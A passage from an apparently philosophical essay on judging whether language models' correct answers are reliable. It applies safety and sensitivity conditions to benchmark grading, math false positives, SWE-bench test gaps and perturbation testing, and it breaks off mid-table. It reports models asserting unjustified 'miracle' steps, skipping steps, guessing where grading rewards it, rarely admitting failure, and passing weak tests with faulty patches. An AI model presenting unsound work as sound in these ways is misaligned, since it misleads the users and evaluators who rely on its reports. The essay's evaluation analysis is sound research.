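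Running a model on the altered question also gives the simplest account of what it would have answered. According to *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), everyone agrees that this account is correct at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. At higher temperatures the account is disputed, because some others require the imagined answer to depend on the actual one. That dependence matters for explaining a single run, but fresh runs are enough for estimating an error rate.

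### A program that always says "healthy"

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that if a disease affects 2% of patients, any program that rarely reports it will usually be right, even if its output is unrelated to who is ill. For example, if 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, a program that labels every patient "healthy" is right for 98% of them. But it also labels all 20 ill patients "healthy", so the sensitivity of that verdict is zero.

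Another program does respond to the disease, but imperfectly. It recognises 19 of the 20 ill patients and wrongly reports illness in 98 of the 980 healthy ones.

| | Always says "healthy" | Responds to the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 901 of 1,000 (90.1%) |
| Safety of "healthy": how often it is true | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 882 of 883 (99.9%) |
| Sensitivity of "healthy": how often ill patients don't get it | 0 of 20 (0%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
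| Safety of "ill": how often it is true | Never says it | 19 of 117 (16%) |
| Sensitivity of "ill": how often healthy patients don't get it | 980 of 980 (100%) | 882 of 980 (90%) |

Outcome grading prefers the program that ignores the patients. The other program's "ill" verdicts show safety and sensitivity coming apart in the opposite direction. Nine in ten healthy patients don't get that verdict, so it is fairly sensitive, yet most of the people who do get it are well, because healthy patients so heavily outnumber ill ones. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the share of ill people whom a test detects. With only two possible verdicts, that is the sensitivity of "healthy" in Nozick's sense, but the adherence of "ill".)

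The three quantities are connected. If *s* is the sensitivity of an answer, *t* its adherence and *r* the share of cases in which it is true, then

safety = *tr* / (*tr* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)).

For the program that always says "healthy", *t* is 1 and *s* is 0, so its safety is *r*, the proportion of patients who are healthy. On a ward where half the patients are ill, its safety drops to 50% and its sensitivity stays at zero.

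A high average can also hide the philosophers' worry, which is that a correct verdict could easily have been wrong. Vandenburgh compares verdicts of this kind to a well-known imaginary court case about a bus crash. The only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80% of the buses in the city. The company is probably responsible, but a different one could easily have caused the crash. In the same way, any one of the 1,000 patients could easily have been among the 20. On a strict reading of safety, which allows no errors in very close cases, the program fails despite its 98% accuracy. Reporting the rates for ill and healthy patients separately makes the problem obvious.

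### Four routes to 30

The same thing can happen with school arithmetic. Mia has 48 stickers and gives away three eighths of them. How many does she have left? The options are 18, 30, 40 and 48. One eighth of 48 is 6, so Mia gives away 18 and keeps 30. Anyone who stops after working out how many she gives away will choose 18, and anyone who just subtracts 8 from 48 will choose 40.

Suppose four models choose 30. The first derives it as above. The second reproduces it from memory, because its training text included the question and the answer. The third always takes the second-smallest option, and the fourth guesses. An outcome grader gives all four full marks.

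If the test's writer always offers the number given away, the number left, 40 and 48, taking the second-smallest option gives the right answer when Mia gives away a quarter or three eighths of her stickers. It gives a wrong answer for one eighth, five eighths, three quarters and seven eighths. This shortcut would score 100% on a test that used only a quarter and three eighths.

Asking the same question ten more times would expose the guessing model, which has about one chance in a million of choosing 30 every time. The other three would keep answering 30. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the question and choose carefully what to keep the same.

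### What counts as the same method

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, raise the difficulty against the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes there is a maple near the house. The process that produced her belief can be described as seeing, or more narrowly as recognising trees by the shape of their leaves. It can also be described as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually very unreliable, although here the obstruction is a pane of glass. Some of these processes are much more reliable than others, so the theory can't settle whether her belief is justified until somebody decides which one counts.

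That decision has to follow a principle. Conee and Feldman compare deciding without one to explaining that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then looking at the winners to find out which type is suitable. They doubt that any principle will work.

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons identifies a process by its algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into outputs, together with the values of any general variables that affect how it runs. For human vision, these include the lighting and how alert the person is. Two people can both multiply correctly using different algorithms, one by looking up the product in a large table and the other by working it out digit by digit.

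This carries over to language models. A tester can record the model's version, standing instructions, temperature and tools, and keep them the same while changing the facts in the question. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls this setup an "arrangement" and includes in it any records, checkers and human reviewers that can affect the output. The description of the arrangement matters, because someone who describes a model with a search tool as "a system that answers medical questions reliably" will be tempted to trust it about a particular patient's condition, when it has only been shown to find published guidelines. Reynolds therefore wants testers to settle the description before they see any results. If the system then fails, they may narrow the description for the next test, but they can't use the narrower one to count the failed test as a pass.

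Some of the settings are hard to keep constant. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's responses can change with the number and version of the processors it runs on, and with how many requests they handle together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services don't give repeatable answers even at temperature 0. According to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes from it, the main reason is that the load on the server varies. A tester who can't control the hardware can treat its variations as part of the method and repeat every question several times.

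These settings also don't determine the algorithm. With the same version, instructions and temperature, a model might look up the answer to one question and calculate the answer to the next. Suppose it has memorised the original sticker question but can also do fractions. When a tester changes 48 to 56, the model has nothing to look up, so it calculates the answer and gets it right. The system as a whole is then safe on sticker questions, which is what a user cares about. But the test hasn't shown how the model reached its original 30, because the new question triggered a different algorithm, much as the grandmother would have relied on her family's word if her grandson had been ill. Tests that hold the system fixed therefore support only indirect conclusions about the algorithm.

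### Which cases are nearby

Vandenburgh gives two reasons not to measure how close two cases are by the distance between their inputs, which can be calculated because computers store images and text as numbers. First, if a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left for a chest X-ray, the world would have been almost the same, but nearly every pixel of the image might have changed. Second, suppose someone hacked the hospital's records and replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an ill patient's. The distance between the two images is zero, but a great deal would have to change to turn the world with the ill patient into the world with the hacker.

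In text, too, the number of words changed is a poor guide to whether the answer changes. Replacing "three eighths" with "five eighths" changes one word of the sticker question and also its answer, while translating the question into French changes almost every word but not the answer.

Vandenburgh instead counts a case as nearby if it is probable enough where people use the system. For example, a program might detect Covid well but also report Covid whenever a patient has SARS. Its Covid verdicts can be safe where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, the same program's Covid verdicts are all unsafe, including the correct ones, because each patient correctly diagnosed with Covid could easily have had SARS instead.

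This also affects how much weight to give to deliberate attacks. Some image classifiers change their output when an attacker alters a single pixel, and many researchers think a model must resist such attacks to be trusted. Vandenburgh argues that safety doesn't require this resistance. Someone could disguise mules as zebras to fool zoo visitors, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know they are looking at zebras. The possibility of a trick matters only if someone is likely to attempt it. A program that detects automated accounts on social media has to withstand attacks, because the accounts' owners have good reason to attack it and nobody can stop them from supplying its inputs. For a program that reads X-rays, securing the hospital's computers might work just as well as making the program resistant to attacks.

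This is good advice for deciding whether to rely on a system, but it is hard to reconcile with another of Vandenburgh's examples. A program tells gulls from warblers partly by whether there is water in the background. Vandenburgh calls its correct identification of a gull unsafe, because it would also have called a warbler over the same water a gull. Yet he says the program could be very reliable in practice, since warblers seldom appear over water. If a nearby possibility means a probable one, a warbler over water may not be nearby, in which case the identification is safe. I would keep the probability standard for safety and describe the program's fault as a lack of sensitivity, because the water would have led it to answer "gull" even if the bird had been a warbler.

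A tester can also use several nested neighbourhoods. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, do this for questions where a model recommends one of two options. They repeat the original question, then reword it, then narrow its context, and finally widen the context or shift it to a related one. If the original question is about managers, a narrower version might ask about HR managers and a wider one about employees in general. The further through this sequence a recommendation stays the same, the better supported they consider it.

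Vardi and Sedoc don't define a reasonable variation, but they insist that testers decide whether one is reasonable without considering whether it changes the recommendation. In their main experiment, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the narrower and wider versions following fixed instructions, and the researchers used all of them. They asked 18 people to classify a sample of 24 variants, and the majority chose the intended category for 23.

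### How many errors to tolerate

Roush sets the thresholds for sensitivity and adherence according to how bad mistakes would be for the evaluator. A hospital whose priority is to avoid sending ill people home will require high sensitivity for the verdict "healthy" and accept some false alarms. Arló-Costa reports that both thresholds are 0.95 in *Tracking Truth*.

Vardi and Sedoc fail a recommendation at a stage if it changes even once. The first stage consists of ten repeats at temperature 1. (They couldn't set the temperature for one model, gpt-5.6-sol, so its repeats weren't strictly comparable with the others'.) How strict this rule is depends on the number of trials. A model that gives a different answer 5% of the time still has a 60% chance of getting through ten independent repeats without a change. It takes 59 flawless runs to rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.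 But the full procedure involves about 30 trials for each recommendation, so a model that changes its answer in only 1% of trials would fail at least one stage about a quarter of the time. Vardi and Sedoc also count the changes at each stage, which is more informative than a pass or fail.

Testers also have to settle the number of trials in advance. Genin describes a researcher who tests a hypothesis at the usual 5% level, collects more data if the result isn't significant, tests again, and stops as soon as it is. Each test has only a 5% chance of a false alarm, but a researcher who keeps going long enough is certain to get one. A tester who keeps writing new sets of variants until a model passes one is doing much the same. For the model that errs 5% of the time, allowing one retry raises the chance of getting every variant in a set of ten right from 60% to 84%.

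Errors also build up over a chain of reasoning. Roush calculates the minimum sensitivity of a conclusion inferred from a premise. If someone's sensitivity to the premise is 95%, and there is a 95% chance at each step that they would not hold the conclusion without the belief they drew it from, their sensitivity to the conclusion is at least about 90% after one step, 86% after two and 81% after three. A tolerance that seems acceptable for a single step may therefore be too loose for a solution with twenty.

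### What each kind of variant tests

Once the method, neighbourhood and tolerance are fixed, which condition a variant tests depends on whether the variant changes the true answer and how far it is from the original case. In the table, the options are always 18, 30, 40 and 48.

| Variant of the sticker question | True answer | What a wrong answer counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Omar has 48 marbles and loses three eighths of them | 30 | Globalised safety |
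| Mia gives away five eighths of her stickers | 18 | An answer of 30: safety and sensitivity. An answer of 40 or 48: globalised safety only |
| A note says that in this puzzle "gives away" means "keeps" | 18 | An answer of 30: sensitivity only |

With Omar's marbles, 30 is still correct, so the variant can show that the model could easily have gone wrong on a question of this kind, but not whether it would withhold 30 if 30 were wrong. The variant also tests adherence, since a model that tracks the truth should still answer 30. But the shortcut always passes this test, because the second-smallest option hasn't changed.

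Changing the fraction to five eighths makes 30 false in a case that could easily have come up. If a model still answers 30, that counts against safety, because it gave a false answer in a nearby case, and against sensitivity, because it kept the answer when it was false. A model that switches to 40 has dropped the old answer, but it still can't be trusted with fractions.

Hardly anyone would write a puzzle in which "gives away" means "keeps", so a model that overlooks the note may still give answers to ordinary questions that are as safe as before. Variants like this are most useful when no closer case would make the answer false. For example, a model that says the capital of France is Paris is in no danger of being wrong today. To find out whether its answer responds to the facts, a tester might have to give it a report that the French government has moved to Lyon. Such a case is so improbable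 that it would hardly count on Roush's measure, and its result is best reported separately.

All of these tests require the tester to know the right answer to each variant. Roush imagines a driver who checks a fuel gauge by reading it, concluding from the reading how full the tank is, and noting that the gauge was right again. After enough readings the driver decides that the gauge is reliable, and would have decided the same if it were broken. Vardi and Sedoc work on questions that have no agreed right answer, so they measure stability, and a model that gives the same bad advice every time would score very well.

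Mathematics needs one further step because its truths could not have been different. The number of stickers Mia has left depends on the story, but the result of the sum itself, like Mathema's 12 × 13, does not. For such truths, Roush looks at how a person's beliefs relate to each other. Someone who knows that one claim implies another will probably believe the second if they believe the first, and will probably not believe the first if they don't believe the second. They don't have to be able to prove the implication, since most people who know simple logical truths couldn't prove them.

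The corresponding test for a model is to change the question and see whether the answer changes as the arithmetic requires. Three eighths of 48 is always 18, so a tester can't check what the model would answer if the result were different. Instead, the tester can ask for five eighths of the 48 stickers, or three eighths of 56.

Anthony Brueckner objected that Roush's conditions measure only how firmly someone believes in the implication. He imagined a person who gets such a belief from a supermarket tabloid headline. Roush replied that a person can believe the headline stubbornly and still not adjust their other beliefs to fit it. A model that has memorised the answer 30 can likewise give it every time the original question is repeated, and still give it when three eighths is changed to five eighths.

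## What a correct answer shows, and how often it hides bad reasoning

An answer of 30 to the sticker question is some evidence that the model reasoned soundly, because sound reasoning nearly always leads to 30 and unsound reasoning often doesn't. The more often unsound reasoning also leads to 30, the weaker that evidence is.

### A formula for hidden luck

Let *p* be the share of a model's attempts that reason soundly, α the chance that a sound attempt ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. (α is usually a little below 1, since a model can reason well and still miscopy the result.) Of all attempts, a share *p*α are sound and correct, and a share (1 − *p*)β are unsound and correct. The share of correct answers that rest on unsound reasoning is therefore

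(1 − *p*)β / (*p*α + (1 − *p*)β).

Suppose 700 of 1,000 attempts are sound, and 665 of those (95%) give the right answer. If the other 300 are blind guesses among four options, they add 75 correct answers. The grader marks 740 answers correct, and about 10% of them come from unsound attempts. The table gives the result for other kinds of question, with the same 700 sound attempts.

| Kind of question | β for a blind guess | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Unsound share of correct answers |
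|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two options | 0.5 | 815 | 18% |
| Choice among four options | 0.25 | 740 | 10% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 665 | 0.05% |

The difficulty of the questions matters just as much. Suppose that on a harder four-option test, only 100 of 1,000 attempts use sound reasoning and the other 900 are guesses. The sound attempts produce 95 correct answers and the guesses produce 225. The score is 32%, which hardly looks inflated, but 70% of the correct answers come from guesses.

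The number of possible answers limits β only when the unsound attempts are blind guesses. If the correct answer on a test is always the second-smallest option, a model that simply picks that option is always right, so β is 1 and the unsound share rises to 31%. A model that remembers an answer is also just as accurate when there are 1,000 possible answers, so the 0.05% in the table is a best case.

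### Counting the best of many attempts

Researchers often let a model try each problem *N* times and count the problem as solved if any attempt gives the right answer. This score is called *pass@N*. If attempts are independent and each has a chance β of being right by luck, a model with no sound approach to a problem still passes with probability 1 − (1 − β)^*N*. If a model can work out 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses at the rest, ten attempts per question raise its expected score from 70 to about 98, and about 38 of those points come from guessing.

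A large answer space makes a lucky guess less likely, but many attempts can still produce one. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. One blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but 1,024 blind guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a small model that they had trained by outcome grading up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME. They had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the reasoning. The small model found a right answer with acceptable reasoning on 26.7% of the problems. When only the answers counted, its score was 31.2 points higher, so for more than half of the problems it seemed to solve, none of its attempts reached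 the right answer with acceptable reasoning.

Mang and colleagues doubt that guessing explains much of this, partly because there are so many possible answers. That argument is good for a few dozen attempts but weak for 1,024, where blind guessing on the problems without a sound solution would have added about 47 points, more than the gap they found. They also have evidence that memory plays a part, since the model could often give the right answer without writing any steps.

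### Solutions that people checked

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions by open models from the Llama and Qwen2.5-Math families. The readers marked a solution as a false positive if its answer was right but it skipped essential steps, broke a rule of logic, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. They were allowed to ignore small slips that didn't affect the answer.

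For the largest Qwen model, the false positive rate rose with problem difficulty, as the formula predicts. Specialist mathematical models did better than general ones. On AIME problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower false positive rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, mainly because the Llama model more often jumped to an answer or made logical errors.

Wang and colleagues also compared pass@N with *best-of-N*, in which a separate scoring model picks one of the *N* attempts to submit. More attempts raised both scores, but a gap between the automatic score and the human one remained. The gap was wider for pass@N, where a single lucky attempt is enough. Researchers often treat pass@N as the score a model would get if the best attempt were always chosen. But if many passing attempts are unsound, even a perfect judge of reasoning would have far fewer good ones to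 choose from.

Their examples show that solutions can go wrong in different ways. In one, the large Llama model wrote a seven-step solution to an AIME problem. It listed deriving a formula, simplifying it and calculating a ratio, but did none of these and still gave the right answer, 245.

In another, a Qwen model had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part of both is 3. A third problem asked for the last digit of an enormous power of 24. The model misread how large the power was, but every power of 24 ends in 4 or 6, and every even power ends in 6. Although a last digit can take ten values, the model only had to choose between two, and it could hardly have gone wrong once it saw that the exponent was even. So β can be high even on questions that aren't multiple choice.

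For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 judges mark more than 5,000 proofs by six models. The judges had all taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. To compare answers with proofs, the researchers took 112 competition problems that have a final answer and had the judges mark the reasoning in solutions that got that answer right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had been about equally good at getting the final answer, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

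Some of the 8% may be marking error. Two judges agreed on about 90% of the proofs they both marked, so Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. The gap between the two models is too large to be explained by marking error. However, o3's invalid proofs may not all mean that it reached the answer by luck, because a model may work out a step and leave it out of the proof.

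Models were already known to leave out steps. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts mark models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found that o3-mini often dismissed essential steps as trivial. They also found that models would spot a pattern in a few small cases and assert that it always holds. This is not a valid proof, but it is quite a good way to find a numerical answer, because competition problems tend to have neat patterns.

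### Types of false positive

Mang and colleagues sorted their small model's false positives into six types, using four human annotators and problems from four mathematical benchmarks.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't 0, when the solution happens to be *x* = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Striking out the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
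| Overgeneralisation | Testing a rule on 1, 2 and 3, then declaring it true for every number | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing *x* = 1003 after some confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest possible one happens to be | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finding −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

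These lapses are all unsound, but they carry different risks. Striking out digits gives a wrong answer for nearly every fraction. A rule that holds for 1, 2 and 3 may well hold for every number if it comes from a competition problem, so overgeneralising can be fairly safe there and unsafe in research. A miracle step could come from memory, a guess or a calculation that the model didn't write down, and how safe it is depends on which of these it was. The number of false positives therefore doesn't measure how many answers could easily have been wrong.

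To see whether stronger models make the same mistakes, the researchers chose 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. On these questions, false positives made up 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

The researchers had picked the questions because unsound reasoning works on them, so we can't use these rates to estimate the rates on ordinary questions. The samples are also small. Four out of 29 is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 31%. But the results show that a stronger model can reason unsoundly on some of the same questions as a weak one.

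### Choosing the better of two responses

Developers also train models to judge other models' work by reading two responses to the same request, writing a critique and naming the better one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that the critique was flawed in 26.10% of correct choices for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model tested.

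In one example, the judge compared two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. The judge chose the right one for its clearer structure and said both were factually correct. The human critic had rejected the other account for its historical errors.

Wang and colleagues explain the contrast with mathematics by the number of possible answers. A judge that can't tell which response is better still has an even chance of picking it. With α at 0.95 and β at 0.5, the formula gives plausible rates of sound critiques, about 60% when the unsound share is 26% and about 40% when it is 44%.

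Guessability is probably only part of the explanation. MATH-500 is easy for many current models, so *p* is high, and a high *p* lowers the unsound share whatever the answer format. The two tasks also had different standards. For mathematics, a model compared each solution with a reference solution, while for pairwise judging it measured how closely the critique matched a human's main points. A critic can have a good reason that the human didn't mention. The researchers labeled 49 critiques themselves to check this measure, and the best model agreed with their labels on 92%.

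### Model graders and newer models

Reading solutions is slow, so most large counts of false positives rely on a model to check the reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tests how well models do this on solutions that have an obvious flaw but a correct answer. Some frontier models judged as few as 52% of these solutions correctly, although they could solve the problems almost perfectly. People were only 6% worse at grading such problems than at solving them. The models often worked out the answer, found that it matched the solution's, and then justified the faulty step.

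This seems to conflict with Dekoninck and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 marked proofs about as accurately as their human judges (89.3% against 90.4%). But judges marking an olympiad proof often have no final answer to check, so they must read the argument. A grader that looks for a matching answer will do worst on false positives, the cases it is meant to catch. The very low rate on MATH-500 may therefore be an underestimate. Mang and colleagues did, however, compare their model judge with human experts and found good agreement, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms) of 0.90.

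If reasoning is written formally, a program can grade it instead of a person or a language model. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write proofs in a small logical language that allows this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score similarly on MATH-500, at 87.6% and 91%, but on one of the proof-writing tasks they scored 35% and 94%. The tasks are too different to show how many of GPT-4.1's MATH-500 answers were unsound, but the results do show that models with similar answer scores can differ widely in their skill at proof.

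Models that pass the same proof checker can also differ in how much they proved themselves. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) lets models leave parts of a proof as assumptions, which an automatic solver then tries to confirm. Two models, Sol and Luna, both passed on 146 of the tasks. Sol proved 93 of those without any assumptions, and Luna only two. Assumptions covered about 7% of the statements in Sol's proofs and 77% in Luna's. Luna's proofs were correct, since the solver had confirmed what they assumed, but the solver deserves much of the credit. Under the ability condition, Luna is closer to Jenny, who got good directions from a stranger, than to someone who knows the city.

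Most measured false positive rates come from 2024 and 2025 models. Newer models reason soundly more often, so the formula implies a lower rate on the same problems. But on problems near the limit of their ability, *p* is low again, and a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

### Tests that faulty code can pass

With code, the main danger is that tests may accept a program that doesn't work, since someone who receives a working program seldom cares how the model thought of it. The same formula applies if *p* is the share of programs that are correct and β is the chance that a faulty one passes the tests.

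SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code, and tests determine whether the change, or *patch*, counts as a solution. One task concerns how Django, a tool for building websites, passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the project's own patch converts the password to text first. The benchmark's test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches would fail if someone had entered a password as a number, such as 12345.

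*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps systematically. It used a language model to write tests for code that the existing tests didn't reach. The model then wrote incorrect patches that still passed, and new tests to catch them. The 30 leading systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these, or about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

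SWE-Bench Pro has harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests weren't better. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

A new test can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that required some peculiarity of the project's own patch. They corrected or removed those tests before calculating the 20% figure. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that the share of tasks with such tests, 53 in 500, doesn't measure how many good patches the tests would have rejected.

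Other audits found fewer faulty patches, largely because they searched differently. When Yu and colleagues ran the tests from an earlier project, UTBoost, on the same 11,041 patches, only 105 (1%) failed. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches generated by one early system, in which 12.75% were incorrect but passed.

Wu and colleagues describe another audit, PatchDiff, which examined 877 passing patches from three systems. When the auditors ran all of the projects' own tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. Automatically generated tests found 260 patches that behaved differently from the reference patch, and most of these had passed the projects' tests. The auditors inspected 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 to be incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the task description often doesn't specify what the code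 should do in unusual cases, so calculating a precise error rate for this benchmark would require a clearer definition of an error.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed patches that had passed SWE-bench and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject working code for reasons such as style, so their standard is stricter than correctness.

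Repeated attempts inflate scores here too. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which models wrote patches for 449 tasks and checked them against generated tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 229 patches that passed, but 50 of them failed a hidden evaluation. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed. The models then revised their patches in response to the test results. Each model gained 22 passing patches, but the number of passing patches that failed the hidden evaluation also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o, so more than half of the apparent improvement was false.

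A test can also reject good work. If it requires a function name that the task never mentions, someone who solves the task from the description will probably fail, while someone who has seen the original patch will pass. α is then close to 0 for honest work, and β is close to 1 for memory. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI gives this as a reason for dropping the benchmark. It found that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed because they had information missing from the task descriptions.

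OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Leading models went from passing 23.3% of its public tasks to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. OpenAI has since concluded that 30% of the tasks are broken and is withdrawing its recommendation, as quoted in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all six benchmarks they audited. Models often lost marks on problems they had solved correctly. When the answer key is wrong, sound reasoning can't lead to the answer it gives, so a model whose answer is accepted has either made a mistake or memorized the key.

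### Guessing and abstaining

Ordinary outcome grading gives a model no reason to admit ignorance, since a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know." If a right answer earns 1 point and *c* is the chance that a guess is right, guessing gains *c* points on average.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason why models make things up. They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and deducting points for errors to match. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering is then worth

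*c* − (1 − *c*)*t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50% an error costs 1 point, at 75% it costs 3, and at 90% it costs 9.

Some multiple-choice exams have long used a version of this rule. With four options and a third of a point deducted for each wrong answer, a blind guess gains nothing on average. The model that knows 60 answers and guesses at 40 would, on average, gain 10 points from correct guesses and lose 10 from the 30 wrong ones, so it would score 60, one point for each answer it knew.

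A higher threshold should also reduce the unsound share, because fewer guesses are graded. In the four-option example with 700 sound attempts, 10% of correct answers were unsound. If the model had abstained on four in five of its unsound attempts, the share would have been about 2%.

This works only if the model can detect when it is guessing. Dekoninck and colleagues found that models reported being unable to solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and all but five of those 114 came from o3. These models had little incentive to report failure, so they may have detected more failures than they reported. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared models' stated confidence with their results on one kind of proof task, and found many of the models so overconfident that a confidence threshold would be unreliable.

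Penalties also don't correct a model that is confident for a bad reason. If a shortcut has always worked on the questions a model has seen, its high confidence may be well calibrated, and it will answer at any confidence threshold.

### When accuracy is enough

If a system is right often enough, its users may not need to care how it reasons. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended roughly this view for computer simulations in 2018, in a philosophical account called *computational reliabilism*. They argue that people can be justified in trusting a computation that nobody can follow if the process behind it is reliable. They look for signs of reliability beyond a test score, including checks on the software and a record of past success. A simpler version for language models would be that a model only has to be accurate in the conditions where it is used.

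There are good reasons to judge by answers alone. Poultry farmers are right to rely on chick sexers who can't explain their skill. Chacón Sartori found a domain in which models' explanations were right more often than their actions, so demanding good explanations can even lead to worse choices. Several of the false positives above would do no harm to someone who only wanted the answer.

But accuracy in one set of conditions may not carry over to another. Suppose two models both score 74% on four-option questions. One reasons soundly on 70% of the questions and guesses on the rest, as in the first example. The other reasons soundly on only 50%, and on the rest uses a shortcut that is right 53% of the time. As long as the questions come from the same source, a user has no reason to prefer either model. If the source changes and the shortcut becomes no better than a blind guess, the first model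 still scores 74%, but the second falls to 60%.

So the simple version holds when people's questions remain like those in the test, in kind and in proportion. People also have to use the model the way the test did. A pass@N score is no guide for a user who has no answer key and must choose one attempt. The grader has to check for what the user wants, which the original Django test didn't do. A high average may still be unacceptable if the errors all fall on the same people, as they do with the program that calls every patient healthy.

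A correct answer isn't enough when people also use the reasoning behind it. A student who learns from a model to simplify 16/64 by canceling the 6s gets the right answer, 1/4, but the same method usually gives wrong answers for other fractions.

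## Varying the question while the true answer stays the same

A tester can check whether a correct answer was lucky by asking the question again with a change that shouldn't affect the answer. The original answer key still applies, so the tester doesn't need to write a new one. Repeating the question can also reveal errors without a key, since a model that gives two different answers to a question with only one right answer must be wrong at least once. Like the question about Omar's marbles, these changes can test safety but not sensitivity.

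### Five kinds of change

It is best to start with the smallest change and alter one thing at a time. If the wording, the options and the language all change together, nobody can tell which of them affected the answer. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool that offers 68 kinds of change and applies exactly one per request.

The smallest change is to send the same prompt again. Only the randomness in the model's choice of words can vary, so a different answer means the original one was at least partly due to chance.

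Next, the tester rewords the question but keeps its facts and options. If the answer changes, it depended on the phrasing, perhaps because the model had memorised the two together. The tester has to repeat the original question first, because an answer that varies when the wording is identical will also vary when the wording changes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran each version of a question once, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of wording from chance.

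In a multiple-choice test, the tester can shuffle the options or replace some of the wrong ones, while keeping the question and the right answer the same. Shuffling shows whether the model favours a position, such as B. Replacing wrong options shows whether the model finds the answer by comparing the options with each other. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) cites several studies in which the order or labels of the options affected models' scores and rankings.

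The fourth change is to add an irrelevant fact. Suppose the sticker question also mentions that Mia's brother has 12 stamps. A model that uses every number in the question might work out that Mia keeps 30 stickers, subtract 12 and answer 18. Its answer to the original question was right only because that question contained no irrelevant numbers.

Finally, the tester can translate the question or change its format, for example by writing "three eighths" as 3/8. A failure shows that the model's skill is tied to one language or layout. Whether this makes the original answer lucky depends on which versions of the question the model will face. A failure in French, for example, matters little if the model only ever gets questions in English.

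The table shows how three of the models that answered 30 to the sticker question would respond. The fourth works out the answer, so it gives 30 every time. The original options were 18, 30, 40 and 48.

| Change | Remembers the answer | Picks the second-smallest option | Guesses |
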